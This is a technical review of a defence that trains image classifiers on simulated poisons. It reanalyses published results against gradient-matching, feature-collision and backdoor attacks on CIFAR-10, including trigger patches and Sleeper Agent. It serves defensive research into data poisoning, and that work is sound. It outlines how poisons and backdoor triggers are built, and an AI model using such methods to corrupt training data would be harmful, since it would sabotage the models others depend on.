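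The last layer of a ResNet-18 receives 512 features, but these plots show only two directions in that space. Projecting the data onto a plane never increases the distance between points, so a clear gap between the poisons and the target is real, but an apparent overlap may hide a gap in the other 510 directions. In the Bullseye case, the overlap is at least plausible because the attack is designed to produce it.

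Each plot also shows a single attack, and attacks vary widely. Xu and colleagues ran gradient matching on 100 airplane images with each of the nine possible wrong labels, training eight networks per attack. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks succeeded every time and 17% succeeded less than 40% of the time. The target in a plot could come from either group. The plots also can't separate cause from effect, because they show networks after training, and any defence that kept the target in its own class would put it on the correct side of the boundary.

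An experiment with frozen features gives better evidence. Geiping and colleagues trained a network with the defence, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer on Bullseye poisons without simulating any attacks. The attack succeeded in 20% of trials, compared with 100% against an undefended network and 10% when the defence was also active during retraining. With 20 trials, the difference between 10% and 20% is two attacks, too few to show that using the defence during retraining helps.

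No simulated poisons or surrogate targets were present while the network trained on the real poisons, so cancellation within the batch cannot explain this result. The protection must have already been in the features. This conclusion applies to the transfer setting, where the attacker cannot alter the features. When the victim trains from scratch, the real poisons help shape the features from the first batch, and no comparable experiment isolates what the features contribute in that case. The test was also fairly easy, because the network had learned the features on CIFAR-10 and then used them for the same ten classes.

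### Smoother loss

A third explanation concerns how quickly the loss changes as the attacker alters an image. In gradient matching, the attacker has to change an image's gradient substantially without exceeding the perturbation bound. For a small perturbation δ, the change is approximately

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x+\delta)-\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(x)\;\approx\;\frac{\partial^2\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta\,\partial x}\,\delta$$

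The second derivative on the right measures how strongly the pixels affect the gradient. If it is small everywhere within the bound, no permitted perturbation will change the gradient much. The attacker needs an image with a sharp region nearby, where a slight change in the pixels changes the gradient a lot.

Not every image has one, which may be why Yang and colleagues found that 8% of the poisons were enough for a from-scratch attack. In the transfer setting, the effective poisons made up about 90% of the total. They attribute the difference to the size of the gradient that the poisons have to match, which has about 11 million entries for a ResNet-18 trained from scratch and about 5,000 for the last layer alone. The comparison is imperfect because their transfer test used Bullseye Polytope, so the attack method changed along with the setting. Taken at face value, the results mean that a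 defence has to neutralise about 40 images in from-scratch training and about 450 in the transfer setting.

Yang and colleagues argued that effective poisons come from sharp regions but did not measure the sharpness. Liu and colleagues, an overlapping group, then plotted it. They varied the perturbation of a training image along two random directions and found narrow valleys in which its gradient closely matched the target's. The loss on the image's own label was higher at the best-matching perturbation than at the points around it. The victim's loss also had a steep peak when they plotted it around all the poisons together. They concluded that the network learns the attacker's perturbations as it lowers this peak. These plots need the same caution as the feature plots, because they show only two directions and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values.

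The two papers' findings seem to conflict on whether effective poisons have a high loss. When Yang and colleagues discarded the training images with the highest loss, they removed many clean images and left too many effective poisons in place. The findings are compatible if the loss on a poison is high compared with slightly different versions of the same picture but ordinary compared with the rest of the dataset, where many clean images are also hard to classify.

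Training on simulated poisons could plausibly flatten these peaks in the loss. The defender's search for perturbations should find the same peaks that an attacker would use, and the weight update then lowers the loss there. When the loss on a poison is low, its gradient is small and moves the weights very little.

Nobody appears to have measured whether this happens. Liu and colleagues plotted the loss for an undefended network and for networks trained with two kinds of added noise, but not for one trained on simulated poisons. They and Yang and colleagues compared simulated-poison training with their own defences, reporting attack success rate, accuracy and running time. The feature plots count somewhat against the idea. Where a defended network puts a poison in the same class as the target, the loss on the poison's own label must still be high, so training has not flattened the peak at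 that image.

Smoothness with respect to the image also differs from smoothness with respect to the weights, which researchers study more often. *Sharpness-Aware Data Poisoning Attack* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tested sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose neighbours also give a low loss. Gradient matching succeeded 74.3% of the time against this method and 73.1% against ordinary training, a difference well within the margin of error. The method did somewhat better against the Sleeper Agent backdoor, reducing its success rate from 91.8% to 79.9%. So if smoothness protects a defended network from gradient matching, finding weights with low-loss neighbours is not enough to provide that smoothness.

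A more mundane explanation is that the defender's perturbations spoil the attacker's. Liu and colleagues found that small changes to a poison can greatly change a network's output, so they can also ruin the poison's match with the target's gradient. Simulated-poison training makes such a change to a real poison about three quarters of the time. When Liu and colleagues added strong random noise to the training images, gradient matching succeeded at most 5% of the time, down from 75%. Their plots show that noise also smooths the loss, so the drop could be due to either the smoother loss or the scrambled poisons.

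Scrambling explains much less in the transfer setting. Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 90% of Geiping and colleagues' trials with random noise at the full bound of 16. In their frozen-feature experiment, the defender did not alter the real poisons, yet most of the attacks failed.

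## How well does it resist gradient-matching and feature-collision poisons?

The defense is most likely to succeed when it simulates the same recipe the attacker uses. Geiping and colleagues tested this case on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a split probability of 0.75, changing only the simulated recipe to match each of seven attacks. Every attack became less successful, and three failed in every trial.

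| Attacker's recipe | Setting | Success, undefended | Success, defended | Upper limit on the defended rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | From scratch | 90% | 0% | 14% |
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% | 10% | unclear |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% | 0% | 14% |
| Gradient matching (squared distance) | Transfer | 95% | 0% | 14% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 100% | 10% | 28% |
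| Poison Frogs | Transfer | 100% | 15% | 34% |
| Convex Polytope | Transfer | 90% | 40% | 70% |

The last column does not come from the papers. It is a calculation from the number of trials, explained below.

In most of these tests the attacker knew about the defence. For gradient-matching attacks on a network trained from scratch, the attacker first trained a stand-in network with the same defence and settings, then crafted poisons on it. According to the 2021 workshop version by Geiping and colleagues, the attacker in the fine-tuning and transfer tests had an exact copy of the defended network that the victim would start from.

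The MetaPoison poisons were downloaded and, unlike the others, could not take the defence into account, so the drop from 69.5% to 10% is weaker evidence. Geiping and colleagues point out that poisons made for one training procedure tend to fail under another, and that new data augmentation or a different learning rate can be enough to cause this. MetaPoison also seems to have needed a network that was easy to poison. Liu and colleagues, who say they followed the same set-up, measured a success rate of only 45% against an undefended network, even though they trained it without random flips and crops.

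### What 20 trials can show

A result of 0% in this table means that 20 attacks failed, which is not the same as immunity. If the true success rate is p, the chance that n independent attacks all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the value of p at which that chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Longrightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

This gives about 14% for 20 trials and about 3% for 100. An attack with a true success rate of 10% would fail all 20 trials in 12% of experiments. The other limits in the table follow the same rule. If the true rate were above the limit, an experiment would produce that few successes less than 5% of the time.

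The limits are loose, but most of the drops are far too large to be luck. Gradient matching went from 18 successes in 20 trials to none, which would happen less than once in a hundred million experiments if the defence had no effect. Small differences between defended rates could be luck. Bullseye Polytope's 10% and Poison Frogs' 15% are two successes and three. The undefended rate for Bullseye Polytope in fine-tuning also differs by one trial between the workshop paper (75%) and the 2022 preprint (80%).

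Convex Polytope is the only row where chance could still explain the drop. Its printed standard errors, 10.00 and 16.32 percentage points, fit 10 trials, not 20, so the attack went from nine successes to four. A useless defence would produce a drop at least that large about 3% of the time. The MetaPoison row uses 10 different targets. A rate of 69.5% is impossible with one network per target, so Geiping and colleagues probably trained several networks on each poisoned dataset, as they did in *Witches' Brew*, where each rate is an average over ten targets with eight networks each. Extra networks make the rate for those targets more exact but add no new targets. If the 10% means one target out of ten, the upper limit on the attack's success rate is about 39%.

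The margins of error printed for the perfect scores are unreliable. The workshop paper puts "±5.59%" beside every rate of 0% or 100% and calls it a worst-case estimate. That number is 0.25/√20, which uses the largest possible variance, 0.25, where the formula needs its square root. The largest possible standard error for 20 yes-or-no trials is 0.5/√20, or about 11 points. Liu and colleagues repeated the 5.59% and seem to have left out the same square root in their other rows. For a success rate of 15%, they print an error of 2.85 points, where the standard formula gives 8.

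All of these limits also assume that the targets are a random sample of the images an attacker might choose. Geiping and colleagues used the same 20 combinations of target and wrong label throughout, so an unusually easy or hard set would affect several rows at once. Xu and colleagues found that some targets are much easier to poison than others on undefended networks, so this is a real possibility.

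### Why the transfer setting is harder to defend

Apart from MetaPoison, the only attacks in the table that still sometimes succeeded were collision attacks in the transfer setting. The early layers stay frozen in that setting, so the attacker can calculate exactly where each poison and the target will lie in feature space.

Suppose the target t is an airplane and the attacker wants the network to call it a frog. Let m(x) be the amount by which the last layer's score for "frog" exceeds its score for "airplane". The last layer is linear, so m(x) = w·f(x) + b, where w is the difference between the two classes' weights. A Bullseye attacker places the average of k poisons as close to the target as possible in feature space, leaving a gap r:

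$$f(t)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}f(p_j)+r\quad\Longrightarrow\quad m(t)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}m(p_j)+w\cdot r$$

The poisons are labeled "frog", so training the last layer pushes each m(p_j) above zero. If the gap is small, m(t) has to be positive too, and the network classifies the airplane as a frog. The last layer can classify all the poisons according to their labels and also get the target right only if w·r is negative and large enough to outweigh the average m(p_j).

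This leaves two ways for the defence to work. It can produce features in which the attacker cannot close the gap within the perturbation bound, but only while the early layers are still training. Or it can make the last layer classify some of the poisons as airplanes despite their labels, as the feature plots of defended networks showed. If the victim fine-tunes, there is a third way, because the early layers can move the poisons' features back among those of the frogs, as they did against the original Poison Frogs attack.

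Gradient matching is a partial exception, since the squared-distance version failed in all 20 transfer trials. But Bullseye Polytope succeeded in only 2 of 20, and a difference of two trials is too small to show that one attack is harder to stop than the other.

The same reasoning helps explain how two other defences did in the same setting. Liu and colleagues proposed adding noise to the training images, which leaves the poisons in the training set, and Bullseye Polytope still succeeded in 35% of transfer trials. Yang and colleagues proposed removing suspicious images during training, which cut Bullseye Polytope's transfer success rate from 86% to 1%, though with poisons limited to ε = 8. If the victim discards the poisons, the network doesn't have to fit them, so the equation no longer constrains the last layer.

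Most of these transfer tests used CIFAR-10 both to train the features and to retrain the last layer. Liu and colleagues note that real transfer learning adapts a network trained on one dataset to another, but they regard their setup as a useful worst case. The Convex Polytope result casts some doubt on whether it is the worst case. In that test, the early layers came from a network trained on CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes, and the attack still succeeded in 40% of trials (four of 10). The attack method is unlikely to explain the high rate, because Bullseye Polytope, an improved version of the same attack, succeeded in only 10% of trials (two of 20). The unfamiliar features may have weakened the defence, but with so few trials, chance could also account for the difference.

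The question matters for developers who want to publish a defended network for others to build on, as Geiping and colleagues suggest. In their frozen-feature experiment, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 20% of the time, with an upper limit of 40%. That is encouraging for people who retrain such a network without the defence, but the experiment kept the same ten classes, and those people would usually want different ones.

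### How many images to turn into poisons

The split probability s matters most in the transfer setting. Geiping and colleagues repeated the Bullseye Polytope test there at three values, and two later papers did the same for gradient matching from scratch:

| Attack and source | Undefended | s = 0.25 | s = 0.5 | s = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullseye Polytope, transfer (Geiping and colleagues) | 100% | 90% | 70% | 10% |
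| Gradient matching, from scratch, ε = 16, 40 passes (Yang and colleagues) | 90% | 35% | 10% | 0% |
| Gradient matching, from scratch, ε = 16, 80 passes (Liu and colleagues) | 75% | 15% | 10% | 0% |
| Gradient matching, from scratch, ε = 8, 40 passes (Yang and colleagues) | 25% | 4% | 1% | 0% |

Attack success falls as s rises in every row. When the network is trained from scratch, even the weakest defense, s = 0.25, stops more than half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. In the transfer setting, s = 0.25 stops two out of 20, which could be due to chance, and most attacks still succeed at s = 0.5.

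Clean accuracy falls as s rises, so defenders have a reason to keep s low. A defender who tuned it on networks trained from scratch, with faint poisons, might settle for 0.25 and a 4% attack success rate. But at that value, Bullseye Polytope succeeded 90% of the time in the transfer test. The rows are not a controlled comparison, because the recipe changes along with the setting, and the attacker knew about the defence only in the transfer test.

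### Repeats by a second group

Yang et al. and Liu et al. published their results in 2022 while proposing their own defences, so they had no reason to favour adversarial poisoning training. It stopped every attack at s = 0.75 in all three of their series. The two papers have the same three authors, though, so the results come from only one outside group.

Yang and colleagues' largest test used 100 poisoned datasets at ε = 8, each with its own target. To keep the experiment reproducible, they took public datasets that the inventors of gradient matching had prepared for a general benchmark. Nobody had adapted these poisons to the defence, although their threat model assumes that the attacker knows which defence is in use.

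All 100 attacks on the defended network failed, which puts the upper limit on the success rate at 3%. That limit applies to all attacks, including those that would have failed without the defence. Only 25 of the 100 succeeded against an undefended network. If the same 25 or so would have succeeded again without the defence, then the defence stopped all 25 working attacks, which is compatible with up to 11% of working attacks getting through. The same calculation for 18 working attacks at ε = 16 gives 15%, so the larger test is only slightly more informative than the smaller one about how reliably the defence stops a working attack.

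For the ε = 16 series, Yang and colleagues made 20 poisoned datasets themselves. They used the default random seeds from *Witches' Brew* to choose the targets and the images to alter, so most of the targets may be the same as in the original experiments. They do not describe crafting any of the poisons against a defended network. Their figures for the undefended network, a 90% success rate and 92.01% clean accuracy, are identical to those of Geiping and colleagues and probably come from the earlier paper. They also report a clean accuracy of 87.97% at s = 0.75 for both the ε = 8 and ε = 16 series. Separate sets of training runs would rarely agree to two decimal places, so it is unclear how much of the ε = 16 series was newly measured.

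Liu and colleagues also made 20 datasets at ε = 16 and do not mention adapting them to the defence either. Their accuracy figures differ from the earlier ones because they trained for 80 passes through the data instead of 40.

Both repeats are easier tests of the defense than the original because the attacker did not adapt the poisons to it. Part of the drop in attack success could come from the mismatch between the attacker's stand-in model, trained normally, and a victim trained with the defense. The mismatch cannot explain the whole drop, because the victim's training already differs from the stand-in's at s = 0.25, where gradient matching still succeeded 35% of the time in one series and 15% in the other. The attacks failed completely only when the defender simulated more poisons.

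It is less clear whether the defence holds up under longer training. Yang and colleagues found that the ε = 8 poisons became more effective when an undefended victim trained for longer, succeeding in 45% of cases after 200 passes compared with 25% after 40. They warn that a defence that holds for 40 passes may not hold for 200. They did not test simulated-poison training for 200 passes, the standard length in the benchmark that supplied the ε = 8 poisons, because it would have taken too long. The 80-pass results show no sign of a problem. At s = 0.25, the attack succeeded in three of 20 cases, compared with seven of 20 after 40 passes, though chance could easily produce that difference.

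Yang and colleagues also tested the defence on a larger problem, TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. They trained from scratch on the benchmark's first ten Bullseye Polytope datasets. Four of the ten attacks worked on an undefended network, and none worked against the defence at s = 0.5. A defence with no effect would produce that result about 4% of the time. Yang and colleagues do not say which recipe the defence simulated, so it may not have been the one used in the attacks.

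## How well does it resist backdoors?

To imitate a backdoor attack, the defender has to add a trigger to the surrogate targets as well as alter the poisons. Geiping and colleagues pasted the same patch onto both the poisons and the surrogate targets to defend against visible triggers. For hidden triggers, they pasted random patches onto the surrogate targets only, then searched for faint perturbations of the poisons as usual.

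The visible version makes patches useless for predicting labels. The defender draws one random patch per class and pastes each onto images of two randomly chosen classes, such as frogs in the poison part and trucks in the target part. At s = 0.5, the workshop paper's setting for backdoors, each patch goes on about six frogs and six trucks per batch. The images keep their correct labels, so a network that predicted the label from the patch would be wrong about half the time. The defender draws new patches and new pairs of classes for each batch.

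Throughout training, the attacker's patch still appears only on images of one class, so it perfectly predicts that class. The defence can only help if what the network learns from the simulated patches generalises to the attacker's.

### The four-by-four patch

In the 2022 preprint, Geiping and colleagues pasted a 4-by-4-pixel patch into the lower right corner of 2,500 CIFAR-10 training images, 5% of the total. These images all came from the class the attacker wanted the network to output, and made up half of it. The trigger patch was either noise, with each colour value set at random to 0 or 255, or a shrunken Firefox logo, which looks more like part of an ordinary photograph.

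| Patches used in the defence | Success, noise trigger | Success, logo trigger | Clean accuracy (noise runs) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (undefended) | 69.9% | 79.7% | 91.8% | 17 min |
| Random noise, sides of 3 to 12 pixels | 29.8% | 66.1% | 92.0% | 20 min |
| Random noise, sides of 8 to 28 pixels | 33.9% | 54.5% | 88.9% | 20 min |
| Optimised patches | 62.7% | 79.9% | 91.8% | 6 h 8 min |
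| Squares cut from other images | 25.8% | 25.6% | 91.4% | 17 min |

Training with random noise patches more than halved the success of the noise trigger but did little against the logo. The defender can't have trained on the real noise trigger by luck, because it consists of 48 random choices between two values, which allows about 281 trillion different patches. The network must have learned to discount noise patches in general. Since this barely helped against the logo, a defender who doesn't know what the trigger looks like can't rely on training with noise patches.

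Squares cut from other training images worked about equally well against both triggers. According to the preprint's text, noise patches were the best defence against the noise trigger, but its table shows a slightly lower attack success rate for image squares. The gap of four percentage points is well within the margin of error, so neither defence is clearly better against that trigger. Against the logo, image squares beat noise patches by 40 points, a difference far too large to be chance.

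The best variant of adversarial poisoning training still left about one in four triggered images misclassified as the attacker wanted. Other defences did worse. Three filters that look for poisons and delete or relabel them left the attack's success rate between 69% and 80% for the noise trigger and between 77% and 87% for the logo. Differentially private training, which limits the influence of individual images by clipping the gradients and adding noise to them, reduced the noise trigger's success rate to 50%, but the logo's rose to 94% and clean accuracy fell to 69%.

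### Why searching for patches gained so little

The defence against targeted poisons depends on searching for damaging perturbations. Searching for patches in the same way took 22 times as long as normal training and did not clearly protect against either trigger.

Geiping and colleagues again used gradient matching to make the optimised patches. They drew the shape and position of each patch at random, then adjusted its colours for five steps so that patched poisons and patched targets produced similar gradients. They suggest three possible reasons for the failure: gradient matching may be the wrong objective for patches, the optimisation settings may be poor, or the search may also need to cover shape and position.

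The search settings are questionable. Each of the five steps changed a colour value by 0.01, so the total change was at most 0.05. If colours run from 0 to 1, that is about 13 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, while a noise trigger sets every value to one extreme or the other. The search can therefore hardly have moved a patch away from its starting point. If it had started from full-strength noise, the result should have been close to the 29.8% for random noise patches. The result was 62.7%, which suggests a fainter starting patch, but the preprint does not state what the search started from.

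That figure is also imprecise. Its printed standard error is 12.28 points. For n success rates between 0% and 100%, the largest possible standard error is

$$\frac{50}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

which is 11.5 points for 20 trials. The result must therefore come from 17 trials or fewer, perhaps because each run took six hours. The experiment shows that one cheap form of the search failed. It does not rule out a better one, but a better one would have to beat image squares, which add no training time at all.

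Searching for an effective poison may also matter less when the poison is a patch. A faint perturbation has to be chosen precisely, because random noise of the same size rarely does what an attacker wants. A patch is conspicuous however the defender draws it, and the network will learn to rely on it if it goes with one class, so varying the patches may be more useful than designing each one precisely.

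### Are mixup, cutout and CutMix special cases?

CutMix cuts a square out of one training image and pastes it into another. Developers use it as data augmentation to make networks more accurate, and Borgnia and colleagues had already proposed it as a defence against poisoning. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that their image-square variant "reduces exactly to CutMix". They see this as a strength of their framework, and argue that the framework also explains why two other augmentations, mixup and cutout, protect against poisons.

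Cutout covers part of each training image with a plain grey rectangle and leaves the label alone. Simulating a patch attack in which every patch is grey also produces correctly labelled images with grey rectangles at random positions. This equivalence holds for the training loop but is harder to reconcile with the loop's objective, which requires the perturbations that best serve the attacker. No search for such perturbations would produce a plain grey rectangle.

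Mixup blends two whole images. The argument is that it matches a simulated watermarking attack, in which the attacker overlays a faint copy of the target on each poison. With λ for the opacity of the overlay, both methods produce the same picture:

$$\tilde{x}=(1-\lambda)\,x_p+\lambda\,x_t$$

The labels, however, are different. Simulated-poison training keeps the poison's label, while mixup blends the labels in the same proportion as the images:

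$$\text{simulated watermark:}\quad \mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde{x},\theta),y_p\big)$$

$$\text{mixup:}\quad (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde{x},\theta),y_p\big)+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big(F(\tilde{x},\theta),y_t\big)$$

When an image of a truck is overlaid on a frog at 30% opacity, the simulated attack trains the network to ignore the truck and predict "frog" with full confidence, while mixup trains it to predict 70% frog and 30% truck. At 5% opacity the two methods are nearly the same, but mixup commonly uses much stronger blends. Mixup also blends every image, whereas the simulated attack leaves the surrogate targets unchanged.

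CutMix has the same problem with labels. The squares in the experiment measured 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, and could easily contain most of a recognisable object. Geiping and colleagues therefore changed the labels to match, so a frog with a quarter of a truck picture pasted in counts as 75% frog and 25% truck. Everywhere else, the method's defining rule is that altered images keep their original labels. CutMix also no longer simulates an attacker, since nobody picks a wrong label or tries to make one image affect another.

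CutMix may work partly because of its mixed labels. They teach the network to weight each region of a picture by its area, and a 4-by-4 trigger covers only 1.6% of the image. The pasted squares can rarely have hidden the real trigger. If a square always lies fully inside the picture, it covers the whole corner patch in one position out of 289 and touches it in 16. The mixed-label explanation is untested, because the image squares differed from the noise patches in content, size and labels, and no experiment changed only one of these. The most informative comparison would be to paste in image squares while keeping the original labels, because that is what the general method prescribes.

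For visible patches, then, a developer gets the best available result by switching on CutMix, without any of the machinery of simulated-poison training.

### The stronger result in the workshop paper

Geiping and colleagues report a much better result in the 2021 workshop paper, where the defence reduced the success rate of "backdoor triggers" from 87.4% to 12.9% on networks trained from scratch. This is a relative reduction of 85%, compared with 57% for noise patches against the noise trigger in 2022 and 68% for CutMix against the logo.

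The two experiments can't have used the same attack. The undefended success rate was 87.4% in one and 69.9% in the other for noise triggers, a difference of more than three standard errors. The workshop paper does not give the trigger's size, its appearance or the poison budget, any of which could explain the gap. According to the paper, the defender used random patches without optimising them. If the attacker's triggers were also random patches, the defender was training on patches similar to the real trigger, which also favoured the defence in the 2022 results.

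The 2022 preprint omits this row from its main table and instead reports the more detailed patch experiments. Those experiments are better evidence because they specify the attack and include a trigger unlike the defender's patches. The 12.9% is best read as the result for a defender who correctly guesses the trigger's style.

### Hidden triggers

Hidden Trigger Backdoor, an attack by Saha and colleagues, leaves no visible patch in the training data. Geiping and colleagues tested it in the transfer setting with a poison budget of 5% and the original attack's triggers, with the defender simulating the same attack during training. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 55.6% to 24.8%. Clean accuracy was 86.4% with the defence and 86.1% without it.

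The drop is more than three standard errors, so the protection is real, but it is weaker than for most of the targeted attacks. It may be weaker because the defender has to protect a whole class of images carrying an unknown trigger, while a targeted attack concerns a single image. The type of attack may also matter, since Hidden Trigger Backdoor is a collision attack on a network with frozen early layers, and targeted poisons also got through most often with that combination. A defender who simulated gradient matching did better against this attack than one who simulated the attack itself.

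The workshop paper and the preprint report the same success rates but give different split probabilities for them, 0.5 in the workshop paper and 0.75 in the preprint's caption. The value of 0.5 is more likely to be right, because the preprint's text mentions 0.75 only for targeted attacks.

### Sleeper Agent, the missing test

Hidden Trigger Backdoor hardly works on networks trained from scratch. Souri and colleagues tested it on three kinds of network trained this way, and it succeeded on an average of about 4% of triggered images, compared with 80% for their own attack, Sleeper Agent. Sleeper Agent is therefore the obvious test for a defence claimed to handle backdoors in general, but no published study appears to have tested simulated-poison training against it.

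The omission is surprising, because Fowl, Goldblum and Goldstein worked on both the defence and the attack. Souri and colleagues tested nine other defences on Sleeper Agent but not this one. In 2022, Liu and colleagues and Yang and colleagues each compared their own method with simulated-poison training, but only on targeted poisons. Both groups also tested their own method on Sleeper Agent, but neither tested simulated-poison training on it.

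| Defence against Sleeper Agent | Source | Success, undefended | Success, defended | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | Souri and colleagues | 85.3% | 69.8% | 92.3% | 91.3% |
| Ordinary adversarial training, ε = 4 | Souri and colleagues | 85.3% | 52.8% | 92.3% | 88.6% |
| Spectral signatures (a filter) | Souri and colleagues | 85.3% | 37.2% | 92.3% | 89.9% |
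| Differentially private training | Souri and colleagues | 85.3% | 13.1% | 92.3% | 70.0% |
| Added noise | Liu and colleagues | 83.5% | 21.5% | 91.6% | 89.8% |
| Removing suspicious images | Yang and colleagues | 78.5% | 11.6% | 94.4% | 88.3% |

The defences in the last two rows are the most promising because they stop most of the attack with a moderate loss of accuracy. Their results are not directly comparable, because Yang and colleagues trained for 200 passes and Liu and colleagues for 40. When Liu and colleagues tested the image-removal defence in their setup, the attack succeeded 23.9% of the time with a mild setting and 9.1% with a stricter one, which lowered accuracy to 86.2%. In a separate comparison, Sleeper Agent succeeded 91.7% of the time against an undefended network and 31.2% against Liu and colleagues' noise defence.

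Liu and colleagues list the mixup result as "strong augmentation" beside their own undefended rate, so mixup appears to lower the rate from 83.5% to 69.8%. But the mixup figure and its margin of error match those from Souri and colleagues to the second decimal, so they almost certainly come from that earlier paper. There the undefended rate was 85.3% and the victim trained for 80 passes. Even this larger drop of 15.5 points could be due to chance, because the standard errors are 5.9 and 10.8 points.

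Mixup's failure here is weak evidence about the version of the defence that simulates gradient matching, because the two methods use labels differently. It would count against the defence if mixup really were a special case of simulated-poison training. The failure does show that augmentation may not stop hidden triggers, even though CutMix works reasonably well against visible ones. CutMix can teach a network to give less weight to small patches in the training data, but Sleeper Agent's training images contain no patch.

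Simulated-poison training may do better, because a defender could imitate Sleeper Agent closely by pasting random patches onto the surrogate targets and crafting the poisons with gradient matching. The network would then repeatedly see patched images with their correct labels, alongside faint perturbations designed to make it misclassify them. The logo experiment suggests this could fail if the random patches look nothing like the attacker's trigger, since the network may learn to resist the wrong triggers. A five-step simulation would also leave out Sleeper Agent's selection of images and its retraining of the stand-in network.

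### Ordinary adversarial training against triggers

Ordinary adversarial training has been tested against backdoors more often, with widely varying results. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) reports that it stopped a backdoor almost completely. The backdoor's success rate never exceeded 5% with the defence, whereas without it the backdoor worked every time once at least 5% of the training data was poisoned. As the share of poisoned data grew, the defended network's training error rose from 2% to 33%, but its test error rose only from 2% to 6%. The network apparently did not learn the poisoned examples, much as the defended networks in the feature plots assigned some poisons to classes other than their labels. However, the task was much easier than CIFAR-10, as the initial test error of 2% shows.

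On CIFAR-10, Sleeper Agent succeeded more than half the time against the same kind of training. Souri and colleagues used a perturbation bound of 4 against poisons with a bound of 16, so the training covered only small changes. A visible trigger goes further outside that range because it changes a few pixels completely. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) found that the type of perturbation matters for this reason. Training on spatial perturbations, which move parts of the image instead of recolouring pixels, gave notable protection against patches, and a hybrid of several types covered a wider range of backdoors. Simulated-poison training was similarly limited, since training on noise patches did not protect against a logo.

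Ordinary adversarial training can fail to stop a backdoor even when the trigger resembles the perturbations used in training. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested it against Grond, a backdoor whose trigger is itself an adversarial perturbation. On CIFAR-10, with three network architectures, the training made the networks much more accurate under test-time attacks but did not lower the backdoor's success rate.

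## Does it resist poison recipes it was not trained on?

A defender rarely knows which recipe an attacker will use, so the most realistic tests use an attack recipe that the defender did not simulate. Geiping and colleagues report such tests in the preprint version of their paper, where the defender always simulated gradient matching and the attacker used something else. The results are in a column headed "Strongest Attack", which refers to the recipe the defender trained on, not the attacker's recipe, which changes from row to row.

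| Attacker's recipe | Setting | Success, undefended | Success when the defender simulates the same recipe | Success when the defender simulates gradient matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | From scratch | 69.5% | 10% | 10% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Fine-tuning | 80% | 0% | 8.3% |
| Bullseye Polytope | Transfer | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Poison Frogs | Transfer | 100% | 15% | 0% |
| Hidden Trigger Backdoor | Transfer | 55.6% | 24.8% | 3.3% |

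Each attack lost at least 85% of its undefended success rate, even though the defender had never simulated it. Each of the two zeros comes from 20 failed attacks, so the upper limit on the true rate is 14%. The printed standard error for Bullseye Polytope fits 12 trials, not the usual 20, so its 8.3% is one success in 12. If the defence had no effect, a fall from 16 successes in 20 to one in 12 would happen about once in 10,000 experiments. The true rate could still be as high as 34%, though. The MetaPoison result is the weakest of the five because it is again based on ten ready-made datasets.

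The defence also stopped Bullseye Polytope in a TinyImageNet experiment by Yang and colleagues. This may be another test against a recipe it was not trained on, but they do not say which recipe their defender simulated.

### Does simulating a different recipe work better?

In three of the five rows, the defender did better by simulating gradient matching than by simulating the attacker's own recipe. This would be strange if it were real, but for the two targeted attacks it may well be due to chance. One attack succeeded on 0 of 20 targets when the defender simulated gradient matching and on 3 of 20 when it simulated the attacker's recipe. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, 23% of the time. For the other attack, the counts were 0 and 2, and the figure is 49%. Pooling both attacks gives 0 of 40 against 5 of 40, which chance would produce about 5% of the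 time, but that overstates the evidence because both attacks used the same 20 targets. In fine-tuning, simulating the attacker's own recipe did better, but that gap could also be due to chance.

The Hidden Trigger Backdoor result is harder to dismiss. Each trial gives a success rate between 0 and 1, and for n trials with an average of m the standard error cannot exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n-1}}$$

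With 20 trials, the standard error is at most 9.9 percentage points for the 24.8%, 4.1 points for the 3.3%, and 10.7 points for the difference between them. The observed difference of 21.5 points is therefore at least two standard errors. It should be more than that, since the standard error reaches its maximum only if every backdoor works on all triggered images or on none.

But the two runs may have differed in more than the recipe. The run that simulated Hidden Trigger Backdoor probably used a split probability of 0.5. If the gradient-matching run used 0.75, some of the gap would come from the larger number of simulated poisons, which matters most in the transfer setting.

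### The strongest-attack argument

Geiping and colleagues explain their results by analogy with ordinary adversarial training, citing Mądry and colleagues. A network that withstands the strongest attack, they argue, should withstand weaker ones too. In ordinary adversarial training this follows from the definitions. All attackers choose from the same set S of perturbations and all want a high loss on the perturbed image, so for any perturbation δ′ in S

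$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta',y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S}\mathcal{L}(\theta,x+\delta,y)$$

If the loss is low for the worst perturbation, it is low for all of them. The only practical worry is that the defender's search may miss the worst one.

Poisoning recipes do not share an objective in this way. The poisons that best match a gradient may be mediocre at colliding with a target in feature space, so no such inequality holds between the recipes.

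Gradient matching is the strongest attack when the victim trains from scratch, but it is not clearly the strongest in the transfer setting. There, it succeeded 95% of the time against undefended networks, while Bullseye Polytope and Poison Frogs succeeded every time. Yet a defender who simulated gradient matching stopped both of those attacks completely in the transfer setting, which a ranking of attacks by strength can't explain.

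A more plausible explanation is that all these recipes affect the network by the same route. The papers on the defence do not make this argument, but it takes only a short calculation. Over K training steps of size η, the loss on the target under the wrong label changes by approximately

$$-\eta\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big\langle g_t(\theta_k),\,g(\theta_k)\big\rangle$$

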